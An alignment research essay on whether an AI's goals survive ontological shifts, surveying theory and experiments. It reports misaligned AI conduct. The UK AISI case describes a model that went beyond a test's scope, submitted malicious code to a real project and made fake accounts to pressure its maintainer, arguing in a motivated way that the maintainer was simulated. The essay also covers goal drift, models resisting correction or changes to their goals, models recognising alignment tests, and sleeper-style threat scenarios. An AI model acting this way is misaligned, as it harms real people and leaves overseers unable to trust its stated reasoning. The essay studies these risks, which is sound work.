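At this point the AI still has several motives involving diamonds, and they can conflict. It might stop to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others. Acquiring the 100 first and looking afterwards would satisfy both motives better. Turner expects the AI to notice such conflicts and rewrite itself until its motives form one consistent utility function, which he calls a values handshake. The AI in his story is therefore incoherent for most of its life, but it always wants diamonds, and its inconsistency only means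 that it gets fewer of them than it could have.

Turner lists how to avoid a catastrophic ontological shift as an open question. The AI might believe that it is a robot with a body and then find out that it is a program running on a server farm. It isn't clear whether its desire to be near diamonds would still activate, or what "near" would mean for a program spread over many machines. Pope's account is less reassuring here than for quantum mechanics, because this discovery changes how the AI describes its own place in every situation, including those where its values used to work.

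A reader worried that training might do nothing to protect the diamond concept. The AI's own wish to keep the concept could then be the only thing that stops it from drifting towards increasingly alien concepts that work better. Turner agreed that this was possible. If so, timing matters a great deal, because the AI can't act on that wish until it understands its training well enough to foresee the drift. If its concept has by then become "whatever sparkles like a diamond", the AI will protect that concept and may stockpile cubic zirconia instead of diamonds.

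Another reader pointed out that the story relies on path dependence, meaning that what a network learns early has a lasting effect on what it learns later. He suspected that this effect is weaker in very large networks, which may maintain many possible solutions at once instead of building on the first that works. He also thought it seemed too good to be true that the quirks of gradient descent would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this is no reason for the plan to fail, and that some people's values seem to have the same convenient properties.

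Turner also cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that networks of different designs learn the examples in real datasets in much the same order. Stronger networks first learn the examples that weaker ones learn, then learn others. The pattern disappeared on some artificial datasets. The finding makes it more plausible that trainers could predict which concepts an AI will form early, but it doesn't show that the AI will still use those concepts later.

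### Soares's objections

Nate Soares doubted that this training would produce a general intelligence. He argued that rewarding only diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that heads for diamonds. Adding tasks that require thought, he said, would also strengthen motives related to understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his mazes and chess games require thought and still end with a diamond, but he agreed that other motives would also form.

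Soares next argued that any desire for diamonds would come with, or give way to, desires for related things, such as glittering objects, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would form instead of a desire for diamonds rather than alongside it. He conceded that failure to form the right motive was one of the main ways he expected the story to go wrong, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training would probably solve the problem. One of his readers had already suggested rewarding the AI for causing more diamond to exist, because an AI rewarded for being near diamonds might come to dislike diamonds that are far away.

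Soares then argued that an AI reflecting on its many conflicting motives has to reconcile them somehow, and that the result depends heavily on how it does so. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb that kills as many. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. A weaker motive can also prevail over a stronger one. A person might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but on reflection side with the unease.

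Turner replied with the Gandhi argument that an AI deciding mostly by how many diamonds will result won't adopt a utility function that leads to none. He thought a motive was most likely to lose out if it directly opposed other strong ones, as a taste for mockery opposes kindness. Desires for diamonds and staples compete only for materials, so the AI could satisfy both, perhaps by making diamonds from one kind of comet and staples from another.

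Finally, Soares objected that Turner had changed the problem. The diamond maximizer was meant to test whether anyone knew how to point a mind at one simple target, and we learn little about that from an AI that makes some diamonds among other things. Turner said he had never claimed to solve the original problem, which he thought was poorly chosen because a mind that cares about a single quantity is unnatural and probably extremely hard to produce.

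Turner's reply about reflection works if the AI uses its desire for diamonds when it makes decisions about itself. A participant in the discussion doubted that it would. He feels an urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, but when he reflects on his values, he treats the urge as a quirk to plan around. The motives that prevail in reflection may be those most closely tied to planning, which in an AI could be curiosity or a desire for power. Someone else suggested training the AI to favor diamonds while it is reflecting, which seems sensible. But Turner's reply also assumes that the AI still shares our concept of diamond when the handshake takes place, and the worry about alien concepts is that it may not.

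### When broader principles absorb old values

Reflection could change an agent's values as well as settle conflicts among them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent might come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Beliefs change in a similar way, as when physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. A utilitarian starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and comes to see most of them as ways of promoting welfare. The utilitarian gives up some of what Ngo calls conservatism, or attachment to existing values, to gain simplicity.

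The new principle can undermine the value it grew out of. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Similarly, an AI that valued emotional connections with people and wanted to appear trustworthy might come to value influence over people instead. Ngo is therefore skeptical when people cite shards as a reason to think AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

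This sort of change can be slow and still be hard to notice. Ngo expects gradient descent to change a network's values gradually, but he doubts that the distance its weights move is a good measure of how much its values change. Most of the AI's goals might stay the same while one turns from an end into a means. The AI could then keep behaving well, but for a different reason. Or it might not work out the broader principle until a new situation prompts it to, like a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

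In the comments, a critic asked why an agent would do this. An agent that values X, Y and Z still values them after discovering that a simple principle W accounts for all three. It might use W as a shortcut, but it would check from time to time that W still served X, Y and Z. An agent that loves Alice and Bob and learns to think about whole economies may try to improve the economy for their sake, but it needn't start loving everyone else.

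Ngo replied that a higher-level concept often changes the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their theology, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. After Darwin, they had a new concept and could also see that the old one had never been clear. Similarly, someone with two conflicting moral rules may have no procedure for choosing between them until they find a broader principle.

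The critic then proposed a simpler case, an agent that wants a certain gear to turn once a minute. Learning what the gear does in the machine gives the agent no reason to want anything else. Ngo answered that the gear might repair itself by replacing its atoms, until it was no longer clear which gear was the original. It might then be much simpler for the agent to care about "the gear that moves the piston". The critic thought that an agent that switched to this description would have discovered what it valued all along.

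By the end, Ngo and the critic disagreed about less than it had seemed. Ngo accepted that an agent has no reason to change a value that is well defined, fits its model of the world and doesn't conflict with its other values. An ontological shift is likely to break at least one of those conditions, so his account seems the better guide to what happens during one. But the critic's agent is safer in one way, because it keeps its particular values X, Y and Z and checks the broader principle W against them. People often forget to do this, and the critic thought that this was how they drift from particular loyalties to grand principles.

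### Which concepts a new model must keep

Mathematics gives some support to the hope that an agent's old concepts will still be there in its new model. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models, $M^A$ and $M^B$, of the same environment. Both agents predict two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can work out hers, whatever latent he uses.

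The theorem assumes that both agents make the same predictions:

$$P[X_1,X_2\mid M^A]=P[X_1,X_2\mid M^B]$$

It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent accounts for everything the two observables have to do with each other. Once you know the latent, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. Given these assumptions, Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy, which means that one can work it out from either observable alone:

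$$\Lambda^A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature from either of two well-separated parts. Once you know it, the exact motion of the molecules in one part gives you almost no further information about the other.

Bob's latent has to contain all the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ share. Alice's latent can be obtained from either one, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Alice needs this redundancy because Bob is free to use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. Her latent has to follow from his under either choice, so it has to follow from each observable alone.

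Alice and Bob can also be the same agent before and after an ontological shift. De Blanc's temperature agent had trouble when its new model had no atoms. But if temperature was a natural latent in its old model, any new model that makes the same predictions about the two parts of the gas and explains how they are related must still determine the temperature, even if it uses a theory nobody has thought of yet.

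The theorem also allows for approximation. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and wants to know whether most of the first batch came up heads. Seeing the second batch leaves her with only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave her with at most about 0.12 bits on average. For most coins the answer is practically certain, but for coins that are very nearly fair it is close to a toss-up. A concept that translates well on average could likewise be almost useless in a few borderline cases, which is a problem if an agent has a reason to seek those cases out.

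Natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem doesn't include a method for finding the translation or guarantee that an agent will go on caring about the result. In *The Plan*, Wentworth writes that the theory explains much less about how a mind represents this information than about what the information is. A reader objects that concepts such as love and humor may depend on the kind of mind that has them, and so be natural for people but not for AI systems. If so, the theorem is more reassuring about concepts like temperature and diamond than about the things people most want an AI to care about.

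Some evidence suggests that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word could refer to. They also cite work by Huh and colleagues (2024) that suggests neural networks largely converge on common internal representations. Finally, they note that engineers have successfully merged several networks into one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the merged networks are usually variants of the same original network and so started out with the same concepts.

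An older experiment, *Asking without Telling* (2020), found both shared and unfamiliar categories in two early language models, BERT and ELMo. It trained a classifier to answer yes-or-no questions from the models' internal representations and to sort its answers into subgroups that nobody had labeled. Some subgroups matched existing categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others grouped items differently, for example by separating large numbers from small ones. The translator that Jha and colleagues built between text-embedding networks is also mixed evidence, because it failed on hospital records.

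### Small steps in one direction

Gradual changes to an agent's concepts can add up to a large change. Suppose each update moves the robot's concept of a coin by 0.001, on a scale where a move of 1 makes it a different concept. If 10,000 updates all move it in the same direction, it moves by 10. If their directions are unrelated, the updates mostly cancel out, and the concept typically moves by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.001=0.1$.

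If something also pulls the concept back towards where it started, even a steady push does limited damage. Let $x_n$ be the total shift after $n$ updates, $d$ the push from each update, and $k$ the fraction of the existing shift that gets corrected each time:

$$x_{n+1}=(1-k)x_n+d$$

The shift then levels off at $d/k$. If each update corrects 1% of the shift, it never exceeds 0.1, however many updates there are.

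Experience corrects concepts in this way when an agent uses them to make predictions. An AI that came to expect cubic zirconia to be as hard as diamond would discover its mistake as soon as it scratched one with the other. But if its *desire* moved from diamonds to cubic zirconia, no experiment would reveal an error. Pope's claim that values adapt as concepts change is therefore a reason for worry as well as reassurance, because values that adapt to every small change will follow a concept even if it drifts far from what the agent first valued.

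One writer on LessWrong imagines a series of AIs, each of which builds the next. Each cares about people but understands this a little differently from the one before, and nothing outside them corrects the difference. But the environment keeps rewarding intelligence, tools and power, so the motive to seek these lasts while the concern for people fades.

Armstrong's advice to compare each new model with the one from training would help catch this kind of drift. An emergency stop triggered only when the scoring rule fails would miss it, because these AIs have a well-defined goal at every step.

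## What experiments on language models show about stable preferences

Nobody seems to have tested what happens to a language model's goals after an ontological shift. Existing experiments test related questions, such as whether a model's preferences are consistent, whether it sticks to a goal during a long task, and whether it would agree to a change in its own character. They can't show whether safety requires unbroken continuity. But some keep observing a model after it has lost track of a goal, which provides evidence on whether such breaks tend to become permanent.

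The 2026 experiments closest to an ontological shift change a model's idea of itself but not its idea of the world. The post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes giving models self-contradictory accounts of who they were, then offering them coherent ones. Models could still prefer the incoherent identity, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weaker form of this pattern. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that models' values changed after a change in what they claimed to be.

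### Replanning and preference cycles

An agent that plans well has to know when to give up on a plan. Suppose the loose-change robot wants coins, has decided to search the living room, and is lifting the sofa to look under it. If it finds nothing there, it could try the armchair or give up on the living room. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* proposed in 2024 that an agent should step back as soon as planning afresh at some level, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Stepping back sooner wastes time arriving at the same plan again, while waiting longer wastes time on a plan the agent is going to drop.

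The rule applies to every level, including the top-level goal. Suppose a model follows its designers' wishes only because it has never examined them, and would abandon them if it did. Its alignment isn't reflectively stable, but this causes no trouble until the model gets better at replanning. That skill would make it more useful, but would also lead it to reconsider everything, including its designers' wishes, and so become misaligned.

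To see whether models follow such a rule, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations and told them to try factoring first, switching to the quadratic formula only if necessary. At intervals in each solution, they asked the model whether it was time to change its approach. GPT-4 answered yes more often just before the point where it had switched, but GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern.

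This measurement was rough. Different wordings of the question produced quite different answers, and the researchers chose one arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that don't factor, but both examples printed in the paper do. One of them, $2x^2-32x+78$, is $2(x-13)(x-3)$, so a model that switched methods on that equation was abandoning one that worked.

The researchers tested consistency with Dominion, a game in which players buy cards to build a deck. They drew six cards at random and asked the model which card in each pair it would rather have. Then they looked for cycles, such as preferring a Village to a Smithy, a Smithy to a Market, and a Market to a Village. Over 50 draws, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When they showed GPT-4 one of its cycles and asked whether it wanted to remove the cycle, it chose to every time, under all six wordings of the question, while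 GPT-3.5 did not.

The researchers suggest two explanations for GPT-4's greater consistency. More advanced models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that includes accepting correction, even though theorists haven't been able to describe such a set. Alternatively, models may have less room for inconsistency as they become more advanced, and will start to resist correction only when almost none is left. The researchers find GPT-4's readiness to remove preference cycles worrying, because a model that drops unstable preferences when it notices them might also drop an unstable commitment to its designers.

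The card game is weak evidence for that worry. A player wants cards in order to win, so someone who discovers a cycle has found a mistake in their strategy, and fixing it doesn't change what they ultimately want. Also, GPT-4 only had to agree that the cycle should be removed. Reversing any one of the three preferences would do that, so its answer doesn't show which preferences it would keep.

### Losing a goal and getting it back

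Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had six language models from 2024 and 2025 run an imaginary investment fund. The instructions told each model to maximize profit, while emails from stakeholders urged it to care about pollution. The two aims required different stocks, so it couldn't serve both. They scored a model's drift at time $t$ as

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

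where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the instructions, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the opposite goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. If the fund has invested everything, the score is simply the share of its money in the wrong stocks.

Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the models, drifted noticeably over 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had the other models take over one of its drifting runs for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to maximizing profit.

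Another test more closely resembles an interrupted goal. The instructions told the model to minimize emissions during a first phase of 16 or 32 rounds, as a means to an end, and then to maximize profit once it had passed a certain threshold. In the hardest version, GPT-4o-mini played the 32-round first phase and the next ten rounds before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift within ten rounds. When the first phase lasted 16 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning did so too.

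Most of the models that failed had correctly identified the new goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited, although the instructions required them to use the whole budget. A fund that started with \$10 million in the wrong stocks and put \$1 million a round into the right ones would still have a drift score of 0.5 after ten rounds. An agent can therefore recover its goal while the effects of actions taken without that goal remain. Endpoint preservation doesn't cover this, because it is a condition on the goal and not on the state of the world. Someone also has to find out what the agent or its predecessor did in the meantime.

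Some models had trouble adopting a new goal. In one test, the same model played throughout, and after 15 rounds Menon and colleagues changed its instructed goal from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though Sonnet usually switched if it could reason at length first. Designers who repair an agent's goal after an ontological shift could face the same problem even if the agent doesn't deliberately resist, because its past behavior may outweigh the new instructions.

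Models recovered more easily in a simulated emergency room, where they were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients' deaths and messages from the administration pushed them to treat the sickest first instead, so drifting from the instructions was arguably the better behavior. After taking over a goal-switching run from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3 and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suspect that recovery was easier here because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

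Throughout these tests, the instructions stated the right goal in words the model understood. A model in an ontological crisis couldn't recover by rereading its instructions, because they would use concepts it no longer had. GPT-5.1's recovery shows that a model can recover from a break if it still has a usable statement of the goal. The results also suggest that longer breaks are harder to recover from, since most models drifted more after 32 rounds than after 16.

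### Asking models whether they want to change

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, directly asked 22 models from five companies which changes to themselves they would accept. For each of 173 traits, such as "honest" or "slow", each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it would want to be modified to have more of the trait, and how much it would want to be modified to have less. The author had scored each trait for how well it fits an aligned AI, and calculated the correlation between those scores and the models' answers, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

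GPT-5-Mini had the highest correlation, at 0.73, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.72. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Every model had a preference against becoming more deceptive or harmful. Most preferred becoming more helpful and honest, but had weak or negative preferences about becoming more obedient or controllable.

The author wanted to know whether alignment is an attractor, a state that models would tend to return to if they could modify themselves, and concluded from the differences between companies that it probably isn't, and that models' preferences reflect how their developers trained them. The conclusion is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it directly. A direct test would require pushing a model away from alignment and seeing whether it comes back.

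The answers may not reveal much about what a model would do. "Deceptive" is an unpleasant word, and a model might reject it for that reason alone. Controlling for how positive each word sounds reduced the correlations by 31% to 77% for every model outside the Grok family and made them negative for all the Grok models. GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although many users had criticized it for flattering and manipulating them. Grok 4.1 gave the same trait the lowest possible rating in one run and the highest in another. The scoring is also debatable, since it counts "docile" as aligned and "independent" as misaligned.

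Models' self-descriptions can still be informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) followed models through training that made them misaligned and then through training meant to reverse it. Their average score for describing themselves as misaligned rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19. Their answers therefore tracked the changes in training. By their own descriptions, the second round of training reversed most of the misalignment, but not all of it.

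### When answers and actions disagree

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a much more serious reason not to rely on what models say. Testers asked Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. They had left its internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

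Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) investigated whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real people. They recreated the moment before the attack, used another program to simulate the internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

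With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they tested this way frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm someone. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

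In a further 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time. The figure was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four models. Järviniemi and colleagues don't take the low figures for newer Anthropic models as proof of better alignment, because those models were more likely to recognize the scenarios as alignment tests. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tools were returning made-up results, so its behavior might differ in a real network.

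The contradiction between Mythos 5's answers and its actions was systematic. It often argued that the maintainer was simulated, and its bad arguments always favored that conclusion. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favor of completing the task. They add that their evidence about what in training caused it is indirect.

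This case resembles a failure of rebinding, although it was not an ontological shift, since the model had the concepts of a real person and a simulated one all along. A rule against harming people does not protect someone whom the agent has classified as part of an exercise. The case is also evidence against containing an agent during a shift by asking it whether its values are intact and letting it continue if it gives the right answers. Mythos 5 could have passed such a check and then attacked the maintainer.

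This inconsistency would have harmed the maintainer and everyone who used the software, whereas a money pump takes money from the inconsistent agent itself. The harm in the follow-up experiments was limited because the model had no connection to the real internet.

### Whether longer reasoning makes errors more random

Other failures have no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

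$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It differs from incoherence among preferences, since a model could have no preference cycles and still answer differently each time.

Suppose a model answers the same question many times and is wrong in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, always choosing the same wrong answer. If you measure the squared distance from the right answer, the error is $2p$ and the squared bias is $2p^2$, so the share due to variance is

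$$\frac{2p-2p^2}{2p}=1-p$$

A model that is wrong one time in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that is wrong nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.1. The measure therefore describes what kind of mistakes a model makes but not how many, so a very reliable model can have a high score.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent they were, meaning that a larger share of their errors came from variance. The fact that hard questions tend to take longer doesn't fully explain this result. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer attempts were more incoherent even though both halves were about equally accurate.

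The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it steadily.

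Averaging $E$ independent answers reduces this kind of error by cutting the variance to about $1/E$ of its original size, but the bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for groups of up to 32 answers. They point out that averaging is often impossible when an agent acts in the world, because nobody can reset the world for another attempt. Averaging also wouldn't have helped the maintainer, since Mythos 5 attacked in every sample with all 16 edits.

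Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that bias could dominate when developers specify the wrong objective. The copper rule would produce systematic errors of this kind, and a more capable robot would make them more reliably.

### Drift over many modifications

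In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explored the alignment drift hypothesis, which holds that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. They compared alignment to the heat in a warm pot. Few arrangements of the molecules keep the pot warm, so random motion tends to cool it, and the burner that keeps it warm will eventually run out of gas.

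They raise an objection to their own analogy. Developers will correct any visible misalignment, so the AI would have to drift into hidden misalignment, which is also a rather specific state. Drift would favor that state only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether there are.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents to see how fast drift might happen. All the agents were aligned at first, but they differed in how likely they were to drift and how likely developers were to notice. The simulation repeatedly let some agents drift and removed those whose misalignment was detected. Alignment declined roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

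The decline slows because selection removes the agents that drift quickly. Suppose that after $t$ steps, the average remaining agent would take about $ct$ more steps to drift, for some constant $c$. About $1/(ct)$ of the agents then drift at each step. As long as most are still aligned, the total loss between step 1 and step $T$ is about

$$\int_1^T\frac{dt}{ct}=\frac{\ln T}{c}$$

If $c$ is 50, the population loses about 4.6 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, and about the same between steps 100 and 1,000. The robot that rewrote itself 10,000 times did worse because its risk of corruption never fell.

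The result depends heavily on the starting population. If very few agents start with a low tendency to drift, a lot of hidden misalignment can build up before selection slows it. Clymer and colleagues also built a four-parameter toy model of gradient descent. In that model, correcting misalignment gradually made the test for misalignment less reliable, and alignment collapsed. When they assumed that a less reliable test would also make the AI less capable, the AI stayed aligned.

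They also ran a quick experiment on real models, fine-tuning them without any pressure towards alignment. They measured misalignment with dilemmas in which a model could follow the law or protect itself. LLaMA-70B hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the hypothesis, and they don't know why the two models differed. They also note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero didn't train it to be harmless or honest, yet its reasoning appears mostly benign. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or not much of a problem, though they think it might describe more powerful systems better.

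A commenter on the post argued that if further training damages a language model's alignment, the model will probably fall back on what it learned from its original training text. It might then behave badly and incoherently, but it wouldn't gain a new goal. If the commenter is right, drift in today's models is less alarming than the post suggests, though a different kind of AI might fail in other ways.

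### A direct test

An experiment that tested this question directly would have to make a goal undefined and later restore it correctly. It would need an invented world, because language models have already read about atoms and quantum fields. For example, researchers could train a model that runs a simulated greenhouse to keep the plants supplied with "glow", which an instrument measures. Halfway through, they would replace the model's instruments and give it a new theory in which glow doesn't exist. The new instruments would measure two gases that had always occurred together. The plants need one, but too much of the other kills the plants.

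One group of models would learn which gas matters before the change, so their goal would never be undefined. A second group would learn it 20 steps afterwards and could operate the valves in the meantime. A third would learn it just as late, but with the valves locked in a safe position until then. All three would end up with the same correct goal. Any extra deaths in the second group during the gap would measure the harm done by an uncontained break. If the third group then ran the greenhouse as well as the first, the break itself would have done no lasting damage.

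A fourth group of models would have to work out the right gas without help, and only some of them would have the old plant records. This would test whether a break makes a good ending less likely. The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models generalize deep values or shallow preferences, might help researchers choose test cases where the two gases lead to different decisions.

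The researchers should judge the models by which valves they open rather than by their answers, because Mythos 5 gave good answers about attacks that it later carried out. They should also check whether any valves opened before the goal was restored are still open, since the investment models never sold their environmental stocks.

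## How far each position's pessimism depends on unbroken continuity

The greenhouse experiment would distinguish two ways an ontological shift could go badly. A model might kill plants while its goal was undefined, or it might finish the shift with the wrong gas as its goal. Nobody has measured either risk for a real AI, but a simple formula with invented numbers can show when making the undefined period safer would help more than improving the goal the model ends up with.

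Let $q$ be the chance that the agent does lasting harm during a shift, $p$ the chance that its goal comes out wrong, and $d$ the chance that someone catches and corrects a wrong goal in time. If the agent goes through $n$ shifts, and what happens in one has no effect on the others, the chance of no disaster is

$$\big[(1-q)(1-p(1-d))\big]^n$$

Suppose there are ten shifts and nobody ever catches a wrong goal, so $n=10$ and $d=0$.

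| Harm during the gap ($q$) | Wrong goal afterwards ($p$) | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.59 |
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.93 |

Making the gap ten times safer helps more here only because the gap was the larger risk. If you swap the two numbers, so that $q$ is 0.02 and $p$ is 0.05, the chance of no disaster is still 0.49. But cutting $q$ tenfold then raises it only to 0.59, while cutting $p$ tenfold raises it to 0.78.

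Correcting wrong goals has the same effect as lowering $p$. With the numbers in the first row, catching nine wrong goals out of ten would raise the chance of no disaster to 0.59, as would cutting $p$ tenfold. Correction would not undo harm the agent had already done during the gap.

Someone who thinks that gaps are harmless in themselves can set $q$ to zero. In the first row, this raises the chance of no disaster from 0.49 to 0.82, and wrong goals account for all the remaining risk. We can test people's actual views the same way, by asking how much of their pessimism would remain if gaps did no lasting harm. With some instructive exceptions, most of it would, because pessimists mainly fear wrong goals that nobody can correct, while optimists count on gradual change or on correction that works.

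### When one failure leads to another

The formula treats the shifts as independent, which they may not be. A wrong goal might cause no disaster at first but give the agent a reason to remove its safeguards. A robot with the copper rule, for example, might take apart its shutdown timer for the wiring. If a wrong goal after the first shift raised $q$ from 5% to 50% for each of the other nine shifts, the chance of getting through those nine without lasting harm would fall from 0.63 to 0.002.

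Correction can also become less reliable. Suppose gaps are harmless, but the goal comes out wrong in 20% of shifts. If developers always catch 90% of wrong goals, the chance of no disaster over ten shifts is 0.82. If they catch 90% after the first shift, 80% after the second and so on down to none after the tenth, the chance falls to 0.31. Developers could also overestimate $d$ from the start if they relied on a model's answers to questions, as the case of Mythos 5 suggests.

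Dependence between shifts can also help. Suppose gaps are harmless and wrong goals could come only from a single flaw in the translation method, which has a 2% chance of being there. An agent that got through the first shift would then get through them all, so the chance of all ten shifts ending well would be 98%, compared with 82% if the shifts were independent. Its designers would also have good reason to test the first translation thoroughly.

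### One large jump in ability

Some pessimists expect one shift to matter much more than the rest. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI becomes able to master fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and its earlier good behavior fails to carry over. He gives human evolution as a precedent, since people who understood genetic fitness didn't start eating in order to increase it, and they invented condoms.

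Soares also explains why an AI's abilities would carry over better than its goals. Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls it towards the goal its designers want. He imagines a company that uses video games to train an AI to accept removal from a game whenever certain characters order it, and also trains it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. He expects the training against self-deception to survive the jump, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. He expects the training to accept removal to fail, because an AI that has been shut down can't pursue its goals.

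This argument doesn't depend on the AI's goal ever being undefined. Soares clearly doesn't require the goal to stay intact at every moment. He says a solution would either keep the AI aligned through the jump or "render it aligned afterwards", and the latter is endpoint preservation. He also thinks it is "silly" to look for provable guarantees of safety. Following Yudkowsky, he is willing to call an AI safe if it has less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

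To put numbers on a view like this, suppose there is only one shift, the goal has a 90% chance of coming out wrong, and nobody can correct it. With a 5% risk of disaster during the gap, the chance of avoiding disaster is 9.5%. With no risk during the gap, it would be 10%.

Aligning the AI afterwards may be harder than it sounds, though. In a companion post about other researchers' plans, Soares says that an AI's new abilities might not come from training. Humans store much of what they can do in culture and textbooks, not in their genes, and an AI might similarly pick up abilities that further training couldn't easily reach. The tools for reading its thoughts might also stop working. Soares imagines researchers who scan animals' brains throughout evolution and become good at decoding what the animals see. When one species invents language and abstract mathematics, these tools are of little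 use for following its thoughts about topology.

Both of these are reasons to expect a low $d$. The AI Soares describes could also threaten the whole world almost by itself, so anyone who hoped to repair it afterwards would first have to contain it. But the danger in the meantime would come from an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal, not from one with no defined goal.

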